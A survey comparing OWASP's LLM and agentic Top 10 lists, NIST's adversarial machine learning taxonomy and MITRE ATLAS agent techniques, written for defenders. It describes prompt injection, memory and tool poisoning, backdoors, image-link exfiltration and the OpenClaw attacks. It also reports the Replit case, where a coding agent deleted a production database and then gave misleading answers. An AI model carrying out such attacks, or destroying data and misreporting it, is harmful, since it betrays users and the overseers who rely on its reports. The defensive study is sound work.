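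*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that Excessive Agency rose to third although the editors had added nothing special to its text. The company concludes that a risk people had already foreseen was now appearing in practice. The incident record supports this reading. An entry written about a passing exploit would be expected to fall in the ranking.

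Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, has criticized the rise. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own faults, and that limiting that agency could leave a company less secure. He may be right about some systems, but he is objecting to the usual remedy of limiting agency, and a system that can repair itself can also do damage if somebody manipulates it. A company could let such an agent propose repairs but require a separate check before it changes anything in production.

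Prompt Injection kept its name while opinions about it changed. Wilson recalled that when the list began, it seemed, like SQL injection, to be something careful developers could largely avoid. He now regards it as unavoidable. The entry lasted because it described what an attacker could make a model do and did not assume that developers could prevent it.

Some of what looks new in the 2026 entry was already in the 2025 text, which covered instructions hidden in images, though the trade site Help Net Security lists attacks hidden in images or audio among the things the entry now covers. The larger change is the material on agents, such as the issue-tracker attack, and on injected text that stays in an agent's memory and affects later sessions.

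The loss of Model Theft is the more doubtful of the two. OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption, which covers an attacker who sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a copy on the answers. That attack does involve excessive use, but the 2023 entry also covered someone who breaks into a server and copies the model's weights. This kind of theft uses almost no computing resources, so it has no obvious place in the current list. It is still possible, and a developer who checks only the current ten names could easily forget it.

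### Why Insecure Plugin Design ended

The 2023 entry was mainly about flaws in the plugins that a model sends text to. A badly designed plugin would accept the text without checking it or act without confirming that the user had permission. For example, a plugin for searching a customer database might accept a complete database command from the model when it needed only a customer's name. Anyone who could influence the model could then read or delete the whole database.

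OWASP dropped the entry a few months after OpenAI withdrew its plugins, but the problem was not specific to OpenAI's product. The 2025 edition grouped plugins and tools as "extensions" under Excessive Agency, and its advice to limit their functions and permissions would reduce the damage in the database example. Invicti now makes a similar point about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Each new connection gives the model another source of text that it may wrongly trust.

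MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept its identifier, so a reader can follow it from one generation of products to the next. To follow the same change in the OWASP lists, a reader has to know that "plugin" became "extension" and that the advice moved to another entry.

Insecure Plugin Design and Excessive Agency overlapped from the start, since both concerned software that could do too much. OWASP combined most of their material, which gave developers one place to look and made room for a new risk. But Excessive Agency is mainly guidance for application builders on choosing and restricting tools carefully, while Insecure Plugin Design was aimed directly at people writing tools for others to use. Those people still need to check every input, even if a careful customer restricts what the tool can reach.

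The weakness lasted longer than the entry's name. "Insecure Tool Design" would probably have been accurate for several more years, though that doesn't settle whether it would have deserved one of only ten places. OWASP has since started a second list for agents, which has more room for risks of this kind.

### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

The System Prompt Leakage entry kept its first name for less than two years. It covered cases where an attacker obtains the developer's standing instructions and finds something useful in them. When the entry appeared in the 2025 edition, ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, a podcast episode with two of the list's contributors, called it an emerging threat.

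By 2026 the system prompt was often only a small part of what an application gave its model without showing the user. Hidden Context Exposure also covers tool descriptions, company policies retrieved from other documents, and further developer instructions. OWASP rates the severity of such exposure from "informational" to "critical", the rating for cases where the disclosed material helps an attacker run code or steal a great deal of data.

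Suppose a bank tests an assistant by asking it in many ways to repeat its system prompt, and the assistant always refuses. A tester going only by the old name might stop there. But an attacker could ask the assistant what actions it can perform and learn that its refund tool has an option to skip the manager's approval. The attacker still hasn't seen the system prompt, but now knows what to ask for in a prompt injection. Under the new entry, the tester should also check the tool descriptions.

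OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover everything in the hidden context. Developers shouldn't put passwords there or rely on hidden instructions to control what each user is allowed to do. In the bank's case, the software behind the refund tool should check for the manager's approval itself, so that an attacker gains nothing by knowing about the option. This advice will still apply if developers start putting new kinds of text in a model's input.

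The old entry failed because its name and scope were too narrow. Attackers could still extract system prompts, and in 2026 they could also extract other material. Two editions therefore describe the same kind of failure in differently built systems, which is better evidence of a lasting weakness than a new entry would have been.

The entries that needed the most revision tended to name one part of a system, such as a plugin, a system prompt or the training data. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency name a kind of failure, so they could keep their names when developers changed the parts. On that pattern, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses looks like the next entry to need a new name. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and applications use them to find relevant documents. Invicti reports that the entry's scope did not change in 2026, but the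 name could become too narrow if applications find documents in other ways. They would still have to stop users from retrieving one another's files.

The pattern has exceptions, and the table's twelve lines are too few to establish a rule. Model Theft was named for a failure but still lost its place. Supply Chain is named for something quite concrete but has survived, probably because the term is broad enough to include any outside model, dataset or piece of software.

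### How much the 2026 reshuffle changed

All ten risks from the 2025 edition are still in the 2026 edition, nine of them under the same name, but only the first two kept their positions. Respan, which makes software for monitoring language models, says of the 2026 edition that "almost everything moved", which is true only of the positions. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the internet-infrastructure company Akamai, describes the change more usefully, saying that the main threats remain and the priorities change.

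Unbounded Consumption climbed the most, from tenth to sixth. Invicti says Excessive Agency did, but it rose only three places. Help Net Security attributes Unbounded Consumption's climb to practitioners, who now give more weight to the cost of running models. The entry's emphasis had changed from making a service unavailable to what OWASP calls cost asymmetry, where a cheap request makes the victim pay for an expensive computation. This is much easier to do to a model that reasons for a long time, or an agent that repeatedly calls other services, than to a simple chatbot.

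Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although its scope grew. The basic mistake is to pass a model's output to another program without checking it. The 2026 text adds terminals that act on hidden control characters in the output, and chat windows that automatically load images from addresses the model supplies. An attacker can steal data through such a chat window by making the model include a secret in an image's address, which the window sends to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Advait Patel, who works on OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling was now safe. The votes and data only rank the risks relative to one another, so a lower rank gives a company no reason to remove its existing checks.

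Help Net Security and Invicti both report that several entries cover more than they did in 2025, including some whose names stayed the same. The two lists differ in one name and eight ranks, but those differences don't show how the definitions widened. Judging by the definitions, the main categories still worked, but several needed a wider scope.

The editors also had an easier task in 2026 than for the previous edition, because OWASP had published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. They now say that a risk belongs on that list once a model can use tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger events. This let them keep all ten existing entries without ignoring the newest kinds of system. With only one list, risks from agents might have displaced some of the older entries. The continuity is real, but it partly reflects the decision to put new material in a separate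 list.

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the reshuffle changes which risk an identifier refers to. LLM07 was Insecure Plugin Design in 2023, System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and Misinformation in 2026. If a company labelled a test "LLM07" in 2025, a new employee could now reasonably assume that it checks for false answers. An ATLAS identifier stays with its technique when the name changes, but an OWASP identifier is unambiguous only if it includes the year, as in LLM07:2025.

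When Eric checked OWASP's website on 5 and 12 August 2026, the main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available to download from a separate page. A guide that relied on the main page that week would have been out of date from the start. Eric recommends checking OWASP's list of published resources instead.

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to outside frameworks. The 2026 edition instead has one appendix that connects all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, two NIST documents and CWE, MITRE's list of common kinds of software flaw. The appendix also states which version of each framework the editors used, so if MITRE later renames or redefines a technique, a reader can look up the old version and see what the OWASP editors meant.

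References to a fixed version of ATLAS stay accurate but become incomplete as ATLAS adds techniques. ATLAS now has monthly releases, while OWASP's editions came roughly 15 and then 20 months apart. At its recent pace, ATLAS would gain dozens of techniques before the next OWASP list. A team that uses the appendix to plan its tests should also check newer ATLAS releases for techniques that belong under the same risk.

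## NIST's taxonomy by attacker goal and capability

Vassilev and colleagues built NIST's taxonomy by reviewing the research literature and consulting experts, and sorted attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. The taxonomy doesn't rank attacks, and it can include an attack without votes or a recorded incident. ATLAS, by contrast, ties its techniques to case studies of particular incidents and demonstrations. One might expect a taxonomy based on goals and capabilities to need less revision, since a new product rarely gives people a new reason to attack.

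The taxonomy covers only the most widely studied and currently effective kinds of attack. By July 2024, one repository held more than 11,354 research papers on attacks on AI systems from 2021 onwards. An attack that interests researchers is therefore more likely to be included than one that criminals use but nobody writes papers about.

### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by:

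- the type of system, predictive or generative;
- the stage of the system's life cycle, mainly training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal;
- the attacker's capabilities, meaning what the attacker can change or reach;
- the attacker's knowledge of the system.

Attacks on predictive systems have three possible goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system reliably and without delay. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

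Five of the six capabilities for predictive systems are forms of access. The attacker may control the model's parameters, its source code, some of its training data or the inputs it receives after deployment, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The sixth is a restriction called label limit, under which attackers can add training examples but can't choose the labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give for them.

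A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is in between. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers study them to test defences against the worst case.

The index of the 2025 edition lists 23 numbered classes of attack under five top-level headings. ATLAS has several times as many techniques and sub-techniques, so a NIST class is usually much broader than an ATLAS entry.

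### A backdoor in a malware classifier

Suppose a security company trains an antivirus model on files that the public uploads to a shared platform. The platform labels each file by running existing antivirus programs on it. An attacker uploads many harmless programs that all contain the same unusual pattern. The platform correctly labels them harmless, and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is safe. The attacker can then add the pattern to real malware.

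The model sorts files, so the system is predictive. The attack begins in training, but the attacker has to return after deployment with a file containing the pattern. The goal is an integrity violation, because the attacker wants the model to misjudge particular files and would prefer the product to work normally otherwise. Making the product useless to everyone would be an availability breakdown.

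This attack requires the attacker to control some of the training data and an input at deployment. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need both. The label limit also applies, because the platform assigns the labels. The attack is grey-box if the attacker knows which features of a file the model examines but doesn't know the model's parameters. It therefore fits the class Clean-label Backdoor (NISTAML.021).

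If the company switched to a different kind of model, the attacker might need a new pattern, but the classification could stay the same. In work the taxonomy describes, researchers planted clean-label backdoors in four kinds of model, using datasets of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

The classification changes with the attacker's access. If the new product let customers correct the labels, the attacker could upload malware containing the pattern and mark it harmless, which would be ordinary Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023). If the company trained only on files it collected itself, the attacker would first have to find another way to reach the training data. The scheme is useful in practice because a company that works through the capabilities can see which access to remove.

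### An instruction in an email

Indirect prompt injection is harder to classify. When an email tells a company's AI agent to send confidential files to the attacker, the system is generative, the attack happens at deployment and the goal is a privacy compromise. The attacker needs to control something the model will read, which here only requires sending an email, and black-box knowledge of the model can be enough.

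The index lists this attack as Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), under Privacy Compromises. Another class there, Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039), also seems to fit, since the attacker is using the agent's access to the files. The goal would be availability if the email told the agent to delete the files, and integrity if it told the agent to change the figures in them. NISTAML.015 appears under all three headings.

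Availability Violations is NISTAML.01, so NISTAML.015 looks like a kind of availability attack even when the attacker is stealing data. Anyone who records an incident by number should also record the heading. The two catalogues' numbers are also easy to confuse, because NISTAML.018 is Prompt Injection while AML.T0018 in ATLAS is Manipulate AI Model.

If the company moved its agent to another developer's model, the attacker might have to reword the email, but the classification would stay the same. If the company stopped the agent from sending anything out, the attacker would probably need a different goal, such as a false summary of the files. And if the new model could reliably tell instructions from data, the class would no longer describe a working attack on that product, though attackers would still want the files.

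### What changed between the editions

NIST numbered the first edition AI 100-2 E2023 but published it on 4 January 2024, and it published the second on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*. NIST released a draft of the third, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

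| Heading in the 2025 index | Type of system | Change since the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Availability Violations (NISTAML.01) | Both | Stayed |
| Integrity Violations (NISTAML.02) | Both | Stayed |
| Privacy Compromises (NISTAML.03) | Both | Stayed |
| Misuse Violations (NISTAML.04) | Generative | Renamed and redefined |
| Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) | Both | Added as a heading |

The first edition called the fourth goal "abuse" and applied it to attackers who used indirect prompt injection to repurpose a system for their own ends. The 2025 index puts indirect injection under the first three headings and lists only Prompt Injection, the direct form, under misuse, whose new definition fits jailbreaks.

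Supply Chain Attacks fits poorly with the other four, because a supplier's product is a route for an attack, not a goal. Its only class is Model Poisoning, which the index also lists under two other numbers. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that this kind of overlap makes the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. Their guide sorts attacks into 11 types by technical method, so an attack keeps the same name when the attacker's aim changes.

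Much of the 2025 revision concerned generative AI. NIST said it had restructured that part to reflect new developments and the ways businesses were using the technology. The revision also added an index, which Vassilev explained in a set of slides would let other people refer to individual attacks precisely, for example in products that check compliance. That gives NIST a good reason not to renumber the classes. NIST has already acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins and has left the correction to a later revision.

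The 2026 draft concentrates on agents, whose security the 2025 version covered in a section of less than a page. NIST (2026) announced a new index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one. The agency described the taxonomy using the same dimensions as before and did not announce removing or redefining any attacker goal.

In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on agent security in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice focused on risks that come from having a model inside the agent, such as hostile data, and set aside ordinary software flaws, such as faulty log-in checks.

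### From "AI" to "SI"

The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use the new term in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. They don't have to change historical documents, so the 2025 edition can keep "AI".

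The order defines SI to cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so an "SI system" in the draft could be an ordinary spam filter. A reader who took the term to mean only systems more capable than people would greatly underestimate what the taxonomy covers.

NIST has no reason to alter a class because of the new wording. No heading or class name in the 2025 index contains "AI", and the numbers begin with "NISTAML", for adversarial machine learning. The abstract of the draft by Vassilev and colleagues matches the 2025 abstract except for the series name and three places where "SI systems" replaces "AI systems". The keywords still include "artificial intelligence".

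A later change in the definition of SI could matter more, because NIST might have to reconsider the taxonomy's scope if the new definition covered different systems. MeriTalk reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a federal definition. That deadline falls in late November, before comments on the draft close.

### Whether goals and capabilities need less revision

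The best evidence that the design lasts is that it fits attacks much older than the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning attacks on worm detectors in 2006 and spam filters in 2008 as availability poisoning. In the spam attack, researchers trained a filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker with little money could now control part of the public datasets that developers use to train models. The class covers this too without rewording, about twenty years after the first attack.

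The defences listed with each class go out of date faster. One family of defences against backdoors tries to reconstruct the attacker's pattern and assumes that it is always in the same place. Researchers then built backdoors whose pattern moves around the image or changes with the input. These are still backdoor poisoning, but the assumption doesn't hold for them. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the agency said supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. A report with more than a year between editions can't provide continuous updates.

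NIST has revised its taxonomy roughly as often as OWASP has revised its list. Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as maintained annually, but the second edition came about 15 months after the first, and the new draft about 20 months after the second. Only two editions are finished, so there is little record to judge.

The stability of NIST's goals is also unsurprising, because almost any harm to a computer system affects its availability, its integrity or somebody's privacy. The tactics in ATLAS have also changed much less than its techniques, although its editors work largely from incidents and demonstrations. The broad upper level of a catalogue therefore seems to last under either design, so any advantage NIST has must be in the classes below it.

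The taxonomy's weak point is its first dimension, the type of system. Attackers' goals and capabilities may not depend on products, but the categories "predictive", "generative" and now "agentic" follow the kinds of system that developers are building. Whenever a new type is added, NIST has to decide which of the old attack classes apply to it. The 2025 index lists energy-latency attacks, which make a model waste power or time, only under predictive AI. Language models can also waste a great deal of both, as OWASP recognises in its Unbounded Consumption entry. NIST's documents are also inconsistent about evasion. The web summary of the 2025 edition includes it among attacks on generative systems, but the index lists it only for predictive ones.

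The agentic index could therefore be evidence for or against the design. NIST says the indexes are meant to help readers find and cite material, so the new one may largely rearrange existing classes. The 2025 index already covered an injected email that makes an agent misuse its tools. If the final edition files an attack on an agent's memory under NISTAML.015, the scheme will have covered a new kind of system without adding a class. If such attacks get their own numbers, NIST will be adding entries much as MITRE does, but less often.

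The two designs also leave different gaps. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared the catalogues in 2025, they found property inference (learning a general fact about the training data) in NIST's taxonomy but not in ATLAS. ATLAS covered code injection under techniques that include unsafe model files. NIST's index had no separate class for it, though NIST does mention suppliers who add malicious code to a model. A literature review seems better for finding attacks that researchers have worked out in theory, and a collection of incidents for finding ordinary malware in new places, such as model files.

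### What defenders have to find elsewhere

Suppose a security team discovers that its agent has emailed confidential files to a stranger. The taxonomy gives the team a name for the attack and a discussion of defences, but not the sequence of steps in an ATLAS case study, which could suggest what the attacker did beforehand and where to look for traces. Vassilev and colleagues also leave conventional attacks on the computers that run a model to other taxonomies, so if the attacker got in with a stolen password, the team would need ATLAS or ATT&CK for that part of the investigation.

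The missing detail matters more for agents than for classifiers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents found that conventional monitoring may miss a prompt injection, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs.

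NIST plans to deal with these problems in other documents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes planned changes to the agency's incident-response guide and possible new guidance on keeping logs. Keeping this material separate from the taxonomy is reasonable, because instructions about logs will probably need revising more often than the definition of a backdoor. But until NIST finishes that guidance, a defender who has classified an attack still has to work out how to detect it.

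NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and capabilities, so it has no class for incidents without an attacker. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so these are not SI control incidents, and the taxonomy covers them. An investigator who finds that an agent has copied a database may not know for days whether an attacker caused it.

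## The entries written for AI agents

An AI agent that copies a database uses tools and credentials its owner gave it, and may be acting on something in its memory. Most chatbots in 2023 had no tools, credentials or memory, so manipulating one usually affected only the conversation. Credentials matter as much as tools because other systems treat the agent's actions as coming from a trusted account.

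MITRE began adding entries for agents to ATLAS in September 2025, and OWASP published a separate list for agents that December. A few of these attacks are new, but most are older attacks on networks or models that now work on agents too. Both organisations, and the companies that helped them, often describe the attacks as new anyway.

### What Zenity and MITRE added

Most of the September entries came from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue that Zenity publishes. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the collaboration. MITRE's release notes list one more, a form of prompt injection called Triggered, in which the planted text takes effect when some event activates the agent.

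Suppose a company's agent reads customers' emails, searches internal documents for answers and updates customer records. An attacker would want to learn what the agent can do, which is the technique called Discover AI Agent Configuration. Its sub-techniques cover finding out which data the agent can reach, which tools it has and what activates it. In this example, anyone can activate the agent by sending it an email.

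The attacker might then look for passwords. An agent's configuration may contain credentials for the services it connects to, and ATLAS lists reading them as Credentials from AI Agent Configuration. In RAG Credential Harvesting, the attacker asks the agent for passwords that employees carelessly left in searchable internal documents, and the agent may include them in its answer. An attacker can request confidential documents in the same way, which ATLAS lists as Data from AI Services.

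The attacker can get the material out through any tool that sends or writes data. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the agent puts the data into a tool's normal input, such as the body of an email or a field in a customer record. This can be hard to notice because sending emails and updating records are among the agent's normal tasks.

AI Agent Context Poisoning lets an attacker keep influencing an agent through its context, which is everything the model receives along with a request. An instruction planted in a chat thread lasts as long as the thread, while one planted in memory also reaches later chats. The Modify AI Agent Configuration technique can have a wider effect, because several agents may share one configuration file and the change remains after an agent shuts down.

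Zenity also contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026. In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, the attacker uses an agent's tools to search for passwords in places such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. In AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, the attacker leaves malicious content where an agent's tools will fetch it. In AI Agent Clickbait, the attacker uses a web page to trick an agent into clicking a link or copying and running a command. In Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker makes the agent delete data with tools it already has.

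Two other MITRE entries concern the tools themselves. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers attackers who create a malicious tool and offer it on a public site, and *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers those who alter a harmless tool that an agent already uses. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, includes both definitions but does not yet link either technique to artifacts, meaning the files, processes or network traffic a defender could monitor.

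### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer and take requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Users extend it with packages called skills, which other people share on a public registry. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, the first ATLAS rapid response report.

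In the earliest case, which MITRE dates to 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. The researcher also made the agent use its skills by typing requests into the chat window, which led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. The security company Conscia reports that other teams found more than 30,000 exposed installations, many with no log-in.

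In the case of 26 January, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it on the registry. They could then make an agent that used the skill run any code they chose. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill seem trustworthy. It was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, though MITRE does not say how many of those downloads came from real users.

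The 1 February attack exploited a flaw in OpenClaw's own software. The victim only had to click a link, and the whole attack took milliseconds. The linked page connected to OpenClaw on the victim's computer through cross-site request forgery, which makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor didn't intend. The page could then turn off the setting that made the agent ask for confirmation, escape the agent's isolated environment and run commands on the computer itself.

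In the 3 February case, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw used to control its model, and the model called a tool that could run commands without restriction. This ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending the agent new orders from a remote server.

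MITRE released its report on 9 February, 15 days after the earliest case and 6 days after the latest. The report already linked to an ATLAS case study for each case. Vectra AI dates two new techniques, Escape to Host and Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, to the February release, so adding them took five weeks at most. But researchers had carried out all four attacks and described them publicly. MITRE would probably need longer for a real intrusion, because somebody would have to reconstruct the events from the victim's records.

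### The new techniques and the chokepoints

MITRE's table for the investigation lists 14 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE labels supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized" and the rest as "demonstrated".

MITRE wrote that it had discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but did not mark which seven. At least six of the 14 techniques were already in ATLAS, including prompt injection, context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration. "Escape to Host" is probably one of the seven. "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" may be another, although it isn't in the table.

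MITRE can't mean "unique" literally, since it adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. That is reassuring for the catalogue, because a technique that fitted only OpenClaw would really be a procedure, and would be obsolete once people stopped using OpenClaw.

Sundar's (2026) announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, adds that the team deduced "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. A chokepoint is a step that many routes of attack share, so blocking it should stop all of them. The investigation report lists the most common techniques as direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changes to an agent's configuration, though it does not use the word "chokepoint".

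A common technique is not necessarily a chokepoint, because an attacker may be able to succeed without it. The link attack of 1 February changed OpenClaw's settings through the browser, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it. Four cases are also too few to establish which techniques attackers prefer, especially when researchers chose what to try.

AI Agent Tool Invocation is perhaps the best candidate for a chokepoint, since an agent can do little damage without its tools. MITRE once named this entry after plugins, but it fits these attacks on a product that did not exist when MITRE wrote it. Protecting the configuration also seems promising, for example by keeping it where the agent cannot change it. However, MITRE listed the mitigations for Modify AI Agent Configuration as "still under investigation" more than four months after adding the technique.

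Conscia reports that OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw behind the link attack in version 2026.1.29. If that number is a date, the fix came out 11 days before MITRE's report. The case study therefore described a procedure that no longer worked on updated copies, but attackers could still try to change another agent's configuration or escape from its container.

The OpenClaw community now also uses ATLAS to organise its project's security risks. Its draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers the agent, its messaging channels and its skill registry.

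### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), connects the entries to incidents.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | EchoLeak |
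| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool or other component is malicious | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
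| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information influences later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's mistake spreads to others | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent is convincing | None |
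| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, describes a version in which an email contains a hidden instruction to reply with the whole conversation and earlier attachments. When the user asks for a summary of the thread, Copilot sends this material to the attacker. The Replit incident involved no attacker: a coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

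Four of the ten entries had no named incident at launch, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the risks were "not theoretical" and Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide, describes the list as built from real incidents. For Cascading Failures, Sotiropoulos instead gives a scenario in which a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and other agents then shut down parts of the network. This could certainly happen, but it is weaker evidence than EchoLeak.

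Mend.io, which sells application-security software, distinguishes OWASP's two lists by whether the model is a component inside an application or has become an actor. It suggests asking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to.

These questions are useful because a company can answer them without deciding whether its product counts as an "agent". An assistant that answers questions from a manual would be a component. If a developer connects it to the refund system, it becomes an actor, even though the model and its name stay the same.

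The division works less well for attacks. The same email could manipulate the assistant before and after the change, but the attack would be classed as Prompt Injection before it and Agent Goal Hijack after it. Excessive Agency, which rose to third on the LLM list in 2026, also covers models that act. A team whose product has tools therefore needs both lists and can expect some problems to appear on both.

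### Which agent entries are new

The table sorts 23 ATLAS entries, the 15 from September 2025 and eight later ones. An entry counts as an old network technique if an intruder could do much the same thing to an ordinary computer system. It counts as an old model attack if it depends on manipulating the model in a way that already worked on chatbots. These are judgement calls, and other readers might move a few entries.

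| Group | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Old network techniques in a new place | Discover AI Agent Configuration and its three sub-techniques; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting; AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Data from AI Services and its two sub-techniques; Modify AI Agent Configuration; AI Service API; Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool; Escape to Host | 14 |
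| Old model attacks with larger consequences | Triggered prompt injection; Thread; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning; AI Agent Clickbait; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 6 |
| No earlier counterpart | AI Agent Context Poisoning; Memory; AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 3 |

Escape to Host is the clearest example of an old network technique, because ATT&CK already had an entry of the same name. Intruders usually get out of a container through a software flaw or a careless setting. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, that needed an AI model only at the beginning. Instructions on a web page led the agent to download and run a script, which then escaped from the container through misconfigurations.

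In the OpenClaw case the attacker escaped by changing the agent's own settings, so defenders have to protect those settings too. Still, a tool that monitors the computer for unexpected commands could catch either attack. The separate ATLAS entry is mainly a convenience that lets a case study describe every step in the same vocabulary.

Criminals have also used OpenClaw in ways that barely involve its model. Conscia reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc put 341 malicious skills on the registry, about 12% of the total, mostly to install a program that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800, or about 20%. Trellix, another security company, describes skills that persuade the user to paste a command into a terminal or install a fake companion tool. These attacks deceive the user rather than the model, as in many older malware campaigns, and Trellix mapped them to ATT&CK.

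OWASP's Identity and Privilege Abuse entry also describes an old problem. In Sotiropoulos's example, a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, leaks from one agent to another that should have fewer permissions. An attacker then asks the second agent to delete a private repository. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a "confused deputy", a term computer scientists have used since the 1980s for a program tricked into misusing its authority.

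The old attacks on models mostly begin with prompt injection. An injected instruction could already control a chat session in 2023, so the Thread sub-technique describes a familiar effect in conversations that now last longer. Exfiltration and data destruction are more serious because the model can act on the instruction. A company can therefore keep its old test but check the files and outgoing messages afterwards as well as the answer. Cunningham and Dotter describe code for testing company chatbots against prompt injection. The tester can choose the model, which should make it easier to repeat a test when the model changes.

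Zenity calls AI Agent Clickbait "a new class of attack" that traditional security models lack. Network security models may lack it, but hiding instructions in a web page is indirect prompt injection. The newer part is that a page can also mislead an agent through its layout, for example by presenting a malicious link as a required next step. Zenity's example, in which an agent researching suppliers downloads a malicious file, is hypothetical.

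The Memory sub-technique is the entry most likely to describe a new kind of attack. An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the model keeps receiving the planted text, and poisoning a model normally requires influence over its training. To poison memory, an attacker only needs to get text into a store that the agent reads later. According to Sotiropoulos, text planted in the attack on Gemini, Google's model, still affected the model's behaviour weeks later.

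This attack grew out of data poisoning. Twitter users corrupted Tay through conversation in 2016, and Sotiropoulos observes that developers increasingly use memory to adapt an agent instead of retraining it, which moves some of the risks of training into everyday use. A separate entry is still useful because the defences differ. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE found that the agent stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each and no expiry date. A developer can fix those faults without retraining the model.

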